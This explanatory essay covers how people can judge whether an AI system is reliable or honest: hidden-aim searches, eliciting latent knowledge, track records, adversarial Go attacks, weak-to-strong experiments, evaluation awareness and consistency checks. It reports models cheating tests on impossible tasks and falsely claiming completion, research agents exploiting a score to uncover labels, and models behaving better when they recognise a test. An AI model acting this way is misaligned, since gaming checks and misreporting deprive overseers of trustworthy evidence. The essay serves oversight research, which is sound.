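Signs of a harmful aim in a model's stated reasoning or inner workings are informative even if the search method is poor, but finding none is reassuring only if the method would detect nearly all such aims. Engineers rarely know what share it would detect. They can plant an aim in a model and measure how often they find it, but an aim that arises during ordinary training may look quite different.

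The tools used to read a model's inner workings can also fail. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, such as which word the model is hiding. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) warns that further training can leave such an oracle unable to read particular concepts, so it may report no secret even when there is one.

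A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence if developers have already used the same search to select or train the system. Suppose a company trains 100 systems, ten of which hide a harmful aim, and rejects the six in which its search finds one. Running the same search again will find nothing in the other four, because the search already missed them. Developers who keep retraining a single system until a probe stops flagging it face the same problem, since they may have removed the deception or only the pattern that the probe detects. A different kind of search that played no part in selection or training would give them better evidence.

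### Eliciting latent knowledge

People could train a system to report what it knows, rather than search it for particular signs. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why this is hard, using the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault.

The system predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, then carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences keep the diamond safe, while others let it disappear and make the camera show a picture of it. Both kinds produce videos that look good, so the search does not favor the sequences that keep the diamond safe. To accurately predict the video from a camera that has been tampered with, though, the system presumably has to represent the tampering somewhere in its activations.

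The owners therefore add a reporter, a part of the network that uses these activations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on simple cases where people know the right answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that could result. The "direct translator" says what the system knows, and the "human simulator" says what a person would believe after watching the video:

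| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guards stop the thief | the diamond | "It's there" | "It's there" |
| The thief takes the diamond in full view | an empty stand | "It's gone" | "It's gone" |
| The thief takes it and fakes the video perfectly | the diamond | "It's gone" | "It's there" |

The reporters disagree only in the last case, which people cannot label correctly because the video fools them. Both get a perfect score on the cases people can label, so training does not favour the honest one. If people mislabel some examples, training favours the human simulator, which reproduces their mistakes.

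More cameras would help against a simple fake, but a more capable system might find a way to fool all of them. Christiano and colleagues want a method that works even in the worst case, so they reject a method if they can conceive of a single way it could fail. A method that fails this very high standard may still usually work. The problem extends well beyond vaults, since a probe trained on statements that people have labelled true or false could learn to detect what people believe rather than what is true.

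*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) states the problem mathematically. It calls an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the one the system considers most probable. A system trained to say whether programs contain errors may learn to predict what its engineers would say, even if every training label is right. Those predictions will be wrong when the errors are too subtle for the engineers to notice.

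They prove that no training method can guarantee an honest system if it selects systems only by their performance in training and the evaluators would make mistakes on some cases outside training. If the evaluators' mistakes during training follow a pattern the system can learn, any system that performs as well as possible will reproduce those mistakes instead of being honest.

The theorem rules out a guarantee but doesn't establish how often training will produce a dishonest system. It also doesn't rule out methods that use evidence beyond behaviour, including the network's internal workings. The proof assumes that people and the system divide the world into the same variables, which makes the problem easier. A system that uses unfamiliar concepts might have no straightforward way to answer a human's question.

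Christiano and Xu have worked on one method that examines a system's inner workings. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes how the method is meant to distinguish the reasons a system might predict that the camera will show a diamond. Ordinarily, the system predicts this because the diamond stays in the vault. If the same prediction arises in an unusual way, people could reject the plan without understanding what the thief would do. They would still need to distinguish tampering from a harmless plan that is merely new.

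Researchers have also begun to test methods on models with known secrets. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) trained models to use a fact, such as a secret word or the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. On these models, activation oracles did better than earlier methods of reading activations. On two of the three tasks, they also matched or beat the best methods that rely only on questioning the model.

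These experiments test something a human simulator would get wrong, because an observer who believed the model's denials would not know the secret. The secrets are simple, though, and the researchers planted them. Chinese models that censor political topics offer a more natural test, since their developers did not design the censorship as an experiment. But people can still check what these models reveal against other sources, which they could not do for a theft that every camera had missed.

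## What a track record supports

People can also judge an AI system by its results, without reading its reasoning or looking inside it. A track record is a system's past results on tasks whose correct outcome became known independently of the system. For example, if biopsies confirmed 990 of a program's last 1,000 skin-cancer diagnoses, a doctor has some reason to believe the next one. The strength of that reason depends on how those 1,000 patients came to be in the record and how closely the next patient resembles them.

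### Justified belief without understanding

Most people can recognise a friend's voice on the phone, but few could explain how they do it. In 1979 the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed process reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if the process behind it tends to produce true beliefs. On this theory, they are still justified in believing that their friend is calling. The believer doesn't have to understand the process or even know that it is reliable, and the process may sometimes fail.

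A single success does not make a process reliable. Durán and Formanek borrow Goldman's example of an espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup today, the next cup will probably be good too. An unreliable machine may make a good cup by luck, but its next cup is less likely to be good.

Durán and Formanek apply Goldman's theory to computer simulations and call the result computational reliabilism. On this view, a scientist is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is reliable, even if nobody could survey its steps. But unlike Goldman, they also require researchers who rely on a testing method to be able to give reasons for thinking that it works. If nobody had to know whether a process was reliable, it would be hard to explain why scientists spend so much effort testing their simulations. This requirement matters for warranted trust because a user choosing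 between two opaque systems cannot act on a difference in reliability that nobody has found evidence for.

### Indicators of reliability

Durán and Formanek describe four sources of such evidence:

- **Verification and validation.** Verification checks that a program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares its results with measurements of the world.
- **Robustness analysis.** Researchers build several different models and see which results they share.
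- **A history of success and failure.** Programmers learn which techniques have worked before and which have caused trouble.
- **Expert knowledge.** Specialists judge the assumptions that go into a program and whether its results fall in a plausible range.

Verification is harder for a trained network than for a climate model, because there are usually no equations the network is supposed to solve. Developers therefore rely heavily on validation, using cases they kept out of the training data.

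As an example of robustness analysis, Durán and Formanek discuss two simulations of a flu epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people, while the other divided the population into regions linked by travel. The simulations agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, but the regional one predicted that 5% to 10% more of the population would catch the disease. The agreement gives researchers more reason to believe the predicted timing than the predicted size. But both simulations started from the same initial conditions, so comparing them could not reveal a mistake in those conditions.

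*Beyond Transparency* (Durán, 2026) extends the theory to machine learning and sorts the indicators into three groups. The first covers technical performance, such as accuracy and error rates. The second covers how well a system incorporates established scientific knowledge, and the third covers what happens when scientists and other communities test and debate its results.

Durán argues that technical performance alone is not enough. His example is a network that the computer scientists Wu and Zhang trained in 2016 to recognise criminals from their faces. They used about 1,850 identity photos, about 1,120 of them of people without convictions, and reported about 95% accuracy. When they retrained the network with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had not simply memorised the photos. Durán objects that the network had no connection to any theory of crime. In 2017, critics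 suggested that it had mainly learned to detect a faint smile, which was more common in the photos of people without convictions. If so, its record is very little evidence of how it would do with photos from another source.

Durán therefore treats reliability as a tendency to give true results over an appropriate range of cases. A track record is evidence of this tendency, but a system can have a good record without having the tendency.

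### Which cases to count

American doctors use a program called NarxCare to estimate a patient's risk of misusing drugs. Durán describes how it wrongly flagged a woman named Kathryn because her pets' prescriptions were under her name.

Suppose such a program is right about 99% of 100,000 patients, but only 20% of the 500 whose pets, like Kathryn's, take these drugs. Her doctor should use the 20% figure, if anyone has calculated it. But if the doctor also takes into account Kathryn's age, medical history and home town, there may be no earlier patients like her to count.

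This is the reference class problem. Durán quotes the philosopher Stefan Buijsman, who holds that reliabilists need a way to decide which range of cases to measure reliability over. A sensible rule is to use the narrowest class that still contains enough scored cases, and to ignore differences that don't affect the result. But to follow this rule, people need to know which differences affect the result, and with an opaque system they may not.

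Computational reliabilism may therefore require some of the understanding it was supposed to replace. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* (Schmidt and Blatt, 2026) makes a similar point about a rescue robot that maps radiation for the police. The map is designed for solid sources, so it may miss contamination from other sources, and gamma rays can hide alpha and beta rays. Someone who knows how the map works will know not to rely on it in a contaminated laboratory, which they would not have learned from a thousand successful trials with solid sources.

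Schmidt and Blatt want developers to give independent certifiers a "construction model" that lists a system's main parts, the design choices behind them, the problems the developers expect and the steps taken to address those problems. This requires much less than surveying every step. It would probably help more with the robot's sensors than with a large neural network, because the network's design does not determine what it learns.

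They also point out that what a person believes depends on how they read the output. If the robot's screen shows "door, 100%", a novice may take this as certain, while an experienced operator knows that the program can be wrong even when it shows 100%. The same program can lead one user to mostly true beliefs and another to many false ones, so a record of its outputs doesn't show how reliable its users' beliefs are.

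### Rare but serious errors

Humphreys argued in a 2020 talk that counting successes is not enough, because a single error can be so bad that people should stop regarding a system as reliable. Durán illustrates this with a face-recognition program that has an excellent record of identifying suspects and then picks out an innocent person, which hardly changes its success rate.

Durán replies that people should first find out what kind of error it was. If the error disappears when they rerun the program under similar conditions, it may have been a random fault. If it recurs, they should look for the circumstances that cause it. A program that fails on people wearing masks can still be reliable for everyone else, so users can suspend their trust only in its results for the affected cases.

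This advice works better for hardware faults than for trained networks. A network normally gives the same output for exactly the same input, so almost every mistake will recur. Testing similar inputs is more informative, because it shows whether the first error was isolated or belongs to a large class.

The required success rate also depends on how much harm an error would do, as Schmidt and Blatt argue. If the robot mistakes a cupboard for a door one time in 100, its operator loses a few minutes, but the same error rate on the radiation map could kill someone.

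### Who answers for the result

Koskinen accepts that Durán and Formanek describe well how scientists use opaque programs. But even an excellent record doesn't remove Koskinen's worry that nobody understands such a program well enough to answer for its results. That includes answering for value judgements, such as how many false alarms to accept in order to miss fewer real cases.

Certifiers could fill part of this gap. A certifier can vouch that a system was right in 99% of cases of a particular kind, and people can hold the certifier responsible if it tested carelessly. It can also count false alarms and missed cases separately, which reveals the system's trade-off between them even if no one chose it deliberately. However, a certifier usually cannot explain a strange result in an individual case the way a colleague could.

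### When to defer to a system

A doctor may have to decide what to do when a program with a better record disagrees with them. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) begins with an argument philosophers have made about human authorities, that if someone is more reliable than you on a subject, you will be right most often if you adopt their answer and set your own reasons aside.

Suppose a program is right about 95% of yes-or-no diagnoses and a doctor is right about 80%, and their errors are independent. They will disagree in 23% of cases, and the program will be right in 19 of every 23 disagreements. A doctor who always follows the program will be right 95% of the time, while one who keeps their own view in a random half of the disagreements will be right 87.5% of the time.

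Lange nevertheless rejects complete replacement. An opaque program gives the doctor no reasons to put in place of their own, and it doesn't hesitate when a case is beyond it. Its success may also lead people to assume that it has already considered everything they know. He proposes that users should withhold or reconsider deference in four situations:

- The question is outside the area in which testers validated the system. For instance, a program tested only on adults may give a diagnosis for a child.
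- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same mistake.
- A human or AI system of comparable reliability disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider, such as a symptom that doesn't show up on a scan.

Under Lange's rule, the user should defer to the system in all but the four situations, and their own reasons then make no difference to what they should believe. This makes the rule closer to complete replacement of the user's reasons than Lange suggests when he presents the system's answer as one reason to weigh among others.

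The fourth exception is easy to abuse, because someone who dislikes an answer can usually think of something the system might have missed. A hospital could check for this by recording every yes-or-no diagnosis on which a doctor overruled the program, and which of them turned out to be right. If the doctors were right less than half the time, their exceptions caused more errors than they corrected.

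Lange thinks few current systems deserve deference by default. To deserve it, a system would need sustained accuracy, continuing checks, and some way for users to notice when an exception applies. He thinks narrow medical-imaging programs with rigorous clinical validation come closest.

### How many successes are enough

A record without failures supports only an upper bound on how often a system fails. Suppose the system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n successes in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ, and testers can rule out, with 95% confidence, any p for which this chance is below 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives an upper bound of about 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

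After 100 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3%. After 3,000, it is one in 1,000. To claim that a system fails less than once in a million trials, testers need about three million trials without a failure. If one trial fails, they need about 4.7 million.

Some AI systems can produce large numbers of trials quickly. One that answers a million questions a day will produce three million answers in three days. But someone has to check whether each answer was right. At five minutes per answer, checking them all would take 250,000 hours, or 125 years for one person working 2,000 hours a year.

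Engineers faced this problem long before current AI systems. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) reports that some safety-critical systems had to have a failure probability below one in a billion per hour. By the calculation above, showing this would take three billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 340,000 years. Even with 1,000 copies running day and night, it would take 340 years.

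*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), by the same authors, explains how little a clean record predicts by itself. Someone who starts with no idea of a program's failure rate and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it only about an even chance of lasting another 1,000. The paper also considers other evidence, such as good engineering practice and models that predict reliability from how quickly failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs. Combining these sources supports stronger claims than testing alone, but not claims as strong as one failure in a billion hours.

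Another idea is to use several programs, so that the whole system fails only if they all fail together. As with several proof checkers, this makes an accidental failure extremely unlikely if the programs fail independently. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli objected that separately written programs may fail on the same inputs, and that nobody can show how rarely this happens without an impractical amount of testing.

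Strigini and Fenton (1996), in *Rigorously Assessing Software Reliability and Safety*, still considered it impossible to demonstrate very high reliability before software went into operation. Using the software provides the missing trials, but exposes users to its failures. A formal proof can avoid this problem because it covers every input, but it applies only to properties that people can specify.

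### Superhuman Go programs

The 3/n rule applies only if the tested cases are representative of later ones. If an opponent chooses the later cases, a system with an excellent record can fail almost every time.

The program KataGo plays the board game Go better than the best humans. Tony Wang and colleagues trained a second program to beat it, as they report in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). The attacker played a fixed copy of KataGo repeatedly, and training favoured whatever won. It learned to beat KataGo without becoming a strong player in the ordinary sense. It leads KataGo into forming a ring of stones around some of the attacker's own stones, then surrounds the ring, and KataGo doesn't recognise the danger until it is too late to save the ring.

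The attacker won all 1,048 games against a version of KataGo that chose moves with almost no search, and 973 of 1,000 games against a version that looked at 4,096 positions before each move. Suppose KataGo had previously won 3,000 games in a row against professional players. That record would have been good evidence, even after the attack, that its chance of losing to a professional was below about one in 1,000. But nobody could have used it to predict how KataGo would do against an opponent who had searched for its weaknesses.

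Finding the attack took a lot of computing, but people could learn to use it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and a member of Wang's team, studied the attacker's games. In February 2023, playing without a computer's help, he won 14 of 15 games against a program based on KataGo.

KataGo's developers responded by training it on positions from the attack. The original attacker then won only 118 of 2,000 games against an updated version with almost no search, and none of 400 against one that searched 600 positions per move. By the 3/n rule, the second result suggests that the attack would succeed less than 1% of the time. However, Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it defeated the updated networks too. In one game, the ring was in the middle of one side of the board instead of in the corner.

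Tom Tseng and colleagues tested more defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). Newly trained attackers still won 91% of their games against a version of KataGo with more training on hand-made attack positions, 81% against a version trained in repeated rounds against new attackers, and 78% against a program with a different type of network. A defence's success against known attacks was therefore poor evidence of how it would do against new ones.

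These results are worrying because Go should favour defenders. The rules are exact, games take little compute to play, and everyone can agree on who won. But the attackers could practise against the program as much as they liked and had access to its network. Someone who uses KataGo to review their games faces no such opponent, so its record against ordinary players is still a good reason to take its advice.

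### What makes a record good evidence

Someone has to establish the right answers independently of the system. If a system is wrong 20% of the time and its scorers accept half of its wrong answers, its record will show an error rate of only 10%. Agreement with experts can also be a poor substitute for the outcome. Durán describes how IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommends cancer treatments, did well in the United States but agreed with doctors in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of the time. The program or the doctors may have been wrong, or the countries may have had different standards of treatment. Patients' later health would be better evidence than the doctors' opinions.

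New cases must also resemble the ones already scored, and using the system can make them differ. Durán mentions a network that predicted which pneumonia patients were at high risk. It rated patients with asthma as low-risk, which was accurate for those in its data because hospitals had given people with asthma more intensive care. If a hospital used the prediction to send such patients home, they would no longer receive the care that had made the prediction accurate.

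A system may also behave differently when tested. In 2015 American regulators disclosed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and fully run their pollution controls only during the test. The test results were accurate, but they did not represent the cars' behaviour on the road. An AI system that can recognise a test could produce an equally misleading record, and training that rewards good test results could teach it to do so without anyone intending it.

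A track record belongs to a particular version of a system. KataGo's updates made it better at resisting the original attack, but an update can also introduce new mistakes. If a company replaces its model every three months, a year-old record of a million successes may describe a system that no longer exists. Changing the model's instructions or giving it new tools can also make a record outdated. Some of the old record may still apply, but testers need new trials to find out how much.

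Finally, nobody should choose which results to show after seeing them. Suppose a company builds 1,024 forecasting programs that guess at random, and asks each of them ten yes-or-no questions about the coming year. On average, one program will get all ten right. If the company publishes only that program's forecasts, readers could conclude with 95% confidence that the program is wrong less than 26% of the time, when it will actually be wrong about half the time. Choosing the best of many systems is a normal part of developing AI, so the chosen system needs a new test on questions that played no part in the choice. Developers can also register every forecast before the outcomes are known and then publish all the results, including those of the programs they abandoned.

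## From tasks humans can score to tasks they cannot

People often want an AI system's help because they cannot find the answer themselves, but the system's track record includes only answers that people could check. Suppose lawyers have checked a system's summaries of thousands of short contracts and found them all correct. A company now wants to use the system to summarize a merger agreement so complex that no team of lawyers could be sure the summary was correct.

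A longer record of short contracts won't settle whether to trust that summary. By Bayes's rule, evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses only if one of them made the evidence more probable than the other did. The table shows what someone should conclude after 100 successes on scored tasks, starting from some arbitrary initial probabilities:

| Hypothesis | Probability before | Chance of 100 successes if true | Probability after |
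|---|---|---|---|
| Right on every task | 30% | 100% | 50% |
| Right on every task people can score, but often wrong on others | 30% | 100% | 50% |
| Right on 90% of all tasks | 40% | 0.003% | 0.002% |

The successes make it very unlikely that the system is right only 90% of the time. They don't show whether it is right everywhere or only where people can score it, because a system of either kind was certain to succeed. Those two hypotheses were equally likely before the test and would remain so after a million more successes.

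*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) describes this problem in AI safety research. Developers could train a system to predict the results of existing honesty tests and hope that it also becomes good at designing new ones. But if nobody can judge the new designs, developers can't directly measure whether the skill carried over. The paper also cites figures suggesting that models behave worse as tasks get harder. On impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed in 29% of samples to have finished.

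### Evidence other than more successes

People trust a calculator's product of two 40-digit numbers because it uses the same procedure for the short products they have checked. A calculator that failed only on products nobody checks would need an extra rule to tell those products from the rest, and nothing in its design suggests one. The hypothesis that the calculator is right everywhere is therefore simpler, which can be a reason to favour it even before any testing.

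This argument is weaker for a trained network, because nobody knows what procedure it learned. It may have learned to give whatever answer its scorers would accept, like the "human simulator" in the vault example, and that rule is also simple.

Training also matters. If developers rewarded only answers that people could score, training did little to discourage errors in answers they couldn't. If someone later corrects the scorers' mistakes, the system's original answers to those questions can be especially informative. A system that gave the corrected answers all along probably learned to answer correctly, while one that repeated the mistakes probably learned to predict its scorers.

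People can also hide from the system which answers they will score. Suppose it summarises 10,000 agreements, and the lawyers then choose 100 at random and spend a month checking each. If all 100 summaries are correct, the 3/n rule puts the error rate for the whole 10,000 below about 3%. The system could not have treated the chosen agreements differently, and the lawyers could not have picked the easy ones. This solves the problem for tasks that people can score with enough work, but not for tasks where no amount of work would settle whether the answer was right.

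### Experiments that withhold known answers

Researchers have imitated the problem with questions whose answers they know but keep out of the training. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, let a small language model stand in for a human supervisor and a larger one for a system more capable than humans:

1. They trained the small model on correct answers, then had it label new questions. Its labels contained mistakes.
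2. They trained the large model, the student, on those labels.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on the correct answers, to find out how well it could have done. Its score is the ceiling.

They measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (ceiling − supervisor's score)

If the supervisor gets 60% of the questions right, the student 75% and the ceiling model 80%, the PGR is 15/20, or 75%. A student that does no better than its supervisor has a PGR of zero. Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, tried this with models from the GPT-4 family:

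| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | over 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | close to zero with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes over 40% when the supervisor was nearly as large as the student |
| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | about 10%, and almost never over 20% |

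Students usually did better than the supervisors whose labels they learned from, probably because the large model already had most of the relevant knowledge and the labels mainly had to indicate which task to do. Burns and colleagues then changed the training to reinforce the student's confidence in its own answers, even when those answers contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%.

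The students also learned some of their supervisors' mistakes. When the supervisor was much weaker, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell as training continued. On the language questions, stopping training when accuracy peaked improved the PGR by 15 percentage points, but the researchers needed the correct answers to find that peak. Larger students, however, repeated fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did.

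It is unclear what happens as the gap between supervisor and student grows. In Burns's experiments, larger students recovered more of the gap on language questions but less on chess puzzles. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) reports that PGR fell steadily in an image-recognition test as the supervisor got weaker, and *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reports larger gains when the two language models were closer in size. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves limits on the student's errors that depend partly on the supervisor's accuracy and on how well its confidence matches that accuracy.

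In many fields, people can score easy tasks reliably but cannot score hard ones. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) therefore trained language models on easy questions and tested them on hard ones. The models improved 70% to 100% as much as they would have if trained on hard questions. The benefit may shrink when the hard questions are much harder than the easy ones, and the models may have memorised some of the answers during their original training.

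*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) argues that models trained to solve easy problems often fail on hard ones. It proposes instead training a verifier on easy problems and using it to judge solutions to hard ones. As with any check, though, a model trained on the verifier's judgments may learn to exploit the verifier's mistakes.

More recent work has tried to improve the methods. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) had a weak model write criticisms instead of labels, and good criticisms improved a stronger model's results on science questions and at following instructions. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic had AI agents search for better methods. The task was to predict which chat answers people prefer. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached a PGR of 23%. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached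 97% within five days, for about $18,000.

The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and programming questions, but another of their methods failed on programming. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's training system, the improvement was half a point, which could easily be due to chance. They think they may have applied the method badly.

The agents also exploited the scoring. They could submit answers as often as they liked, so they sometimes changed a single answer and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. They trained many copies of a model and kept the one that scored best. The 97% may therefore be too high. More fundamentally, the agents made progress by following a score that the researchers calculated from correct answers, and nobody could give them such a score for tasks that people cannot score.

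Burns and colleagues give two other reasons their experiment may be easier than the real problem. Their large models had learned from text by people who could do the tasks, so the skills may have been unusually easy to bring out. Future systems will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, which would make it easier for them to learn a human supervisor's mistakes.

Withholding answers also limits researchers to questions that people have already answered, and the real tasks that people cannot score may be too hard for people to solve. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two ways to imitate those tasks more closely. Non-experts could supervise work that experts then score, or researchers could use problems that people solved only after the model's training data ended.

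### When a system can recognise a test

If a system is right only on the tasks that people score, the reason may be that the other tasks are harder. The system may also recognise when it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently. Researchers measure this ability by looking for remarks about tests in the model's chain of thought or for signs of it in the model's activations. They can also tell a model that it is being tested and see whether its behaviour changes.

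*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained probes on six models to distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones. In each model's best layer, the probe's AUROC was above 0.7, which means it ranks a randomly chosen test prompt above a randomly chosen ordinary one more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. As with any probe, this doesn't show that the models act on the difference.

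In November 2026, OpenAI researchers compared how six models behaved in a safety test of whether they respect warnings with how they behaved in similar real uses of Codex, the company's programming tool. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the models mentioned being in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, depending on the model, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real uses.

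All six models did 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points worse in the test than in real use. When they correctly guessed what the test measured, they succeeded 61.3% of the time. When they thought it was checking whether they would resist malicious instructions hidden in the material, they succeeded 22.8% of the time, perhaps because they mistook the warnings for such instructions. Evaluation awareness can therefore make a system look less safe than it is, although the test runs and real uses were only roughly comparable.

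Anthropic uses a stricter measure, counting a conversation only if the model's inner workings suggest that recognising the test affected something the model did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the automated safety-audit conversations with Claude Mythos 5.2 met this criterion, against 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures are not comparable with OpenAI's, which count what models wrote. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't estimate how much the recognition changed the model's behaviour, or whether the change was for better or worse.

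A small experiment suggests how large the effect can be. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the same sentence added, Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment used a single task, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

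Suppose a model takes shortcuts 7% of the time when it recognises a test and 34% of the time otherwise. If it recognises 80% of the tests, testers will measure a rate of about 12%. If it mistakes 10% of real tasks for tests, its rate in real use will be about 31%. More tests of the same kind would only make the 12% estimate more precise.

Developers can also try to suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi quotes Anthropic's finding that doing this in Opus 4.6 modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, such as helping with harmful requests. This may mean that the ordinary tests made the model look safer than it is. But wondering whether a request is a test may also be part of how the model recognises harmful requests, in which case it would wonder about them in real use too.

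Models seem to be recognising tests more often, and training may contribute to this. *Tim Hua's Shortform* summarises Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 became more aware of tests later in its training. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports a research lab's finding that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of American models within a few months. According to *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* (Kumari), Anthropic also acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than researchers can detect.

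More realistic tests help, but they may not stay realistic enough as models improve. OpenAI says that newer models can detect small inconsistencies in simulated tools, even when developers build the test from real conversations. Scoring a random sample of real work avoids this problem, but it can reveal a catastrophic action only after the system has taken it.

### Checking whether answers contradict each other

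People can sometimes tell that a system is wrong without knowing the right answer. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed asking a system related questions and looking for answers that cannot all be true.

For example, a pensions official asks an AI system four questions and gets these answers:

- The reform will pass: 60%.
- If it passes, the deficit will fall: 70%.
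- If it doesn't pass, the deficit will fall: 20%.
- The deficit will fall: 65%.

The first three answers imply that the deficit will fall with probability 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 50%, so at least one of the four is wrong, but the official cannot tell which. Changing the last answer to 50% would remove the contradiction, but so would a 90% chance that the reform passes, or a 95% chance that it reduces the deficit if it passes.

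Such checks have exposed errors in systems that play chess far better than people. Rotating or reflecting the board does not change who should win if there are no pawns and neither side can castle. Fluri and colleagues tested this on 200,000 positions with Leela Chess Zero, a program that rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. In 0.6% of cases, the rating changed by more than 0.25. Anyone who knows the rules can see that at least one of the two ratings must be wrong. With a similar check, the researchers found a position from a master-level game where Leela recommended a move that reduced the chance of winning from 68% to zero.

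Language models were much less consistent at the time. GPT-4's forecasts seriously violated Bayes's rule in 58.8% of the cases tested. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), most newer models handled related prediction-market questions consistently. But *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur et al., 2026) found that a forecasting system based on GPT-5.1 still contradicted itself when it answered related questions separately.

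A perfectly consistent system can still be wrong. If it assigns a probability of 100% to every event in a single detailed future, it will never contradict itself, however mistaken it is. A system can also be consistent on every task but right only on the scored ones. Contradictions are therefore good evidence against a system, but consistency is much weaker evidence in its favour.

Consistency provides some evidence of accuracy if nobody has trained the system to be consistent. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) found that models with fewer contradictions also tended to forecast more accurately, with a correlation above 0.9 for some kinds of check. They then built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to remove particular contradictions. It did better on those checks, but not on others, and its forecasts were no more accurate.

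Yuan and colleagues got better results by training a model on both consistency and forecasts whose outcomes were known. The trained model removed 82% to 90% of the inconsistency in the GPT-5.1 system's forecasts, depending on the measure, and reduced their average squared error by about 9%. Another method, which used a language model without this training, removed every contradiction but increased the error by about 4%, so someone who looked only at consistency would have chosen the less accurate method.

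Improving accuracy can also improve consistency. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites earlier work in which training models on the outcomes of real events made their forecasts less contradictory.

### Waiting for the outcome

Researchers can easily score a forecast of next month's inflation, but only after the month has passed. They use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. In Yuan's study, the GPT-5.1 system scored about 0.152 before the corrections and 0.138 after them.

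Forecasting has an important advantage over other tests because the testers don't know the outcome when the system answers, so it cannot do well by guessing what they want to hear. Even if the system recognises the test, it still has to forecast well to score well. But it may put less effort into forecasts it doesn't expect anyone to score, so testers should mix their questions with ordinary ones.

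The scores can come quickly. Yuan and colleagues tested their method on 1,587 questions released between May and July 2026 and published the results in November. Paleka and colleagues released 3,000 sets of related questions that resolve by 2028. People can check answers to these questions for contradictions now and score them later.

Few decisions can wait 30 years to see whether a forecast was right. The official could instead look at how accuracy changes as forecasts reach further ahead. If a system does well at one month, slightly worse at one year and worse again at three years, it is reasonable to expect a further decline at five. Extending the trend to 30 years is much riskier, because slow changes such as a falling birth rate hardly affect short-term forecasts. Many forecasts also depend on the same events, so 1,000 correct forecasts during steady growth may show little about how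 the system would do in a recession.

Some forecasts can never be scored. The official needs to compare the deficit in 30 years if the reform passes with the deficit if it doesn't. Only one of those will happen, so even in 30 years nobody will be able to score both forecasts.

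## Using AI systems to judge other AI systems

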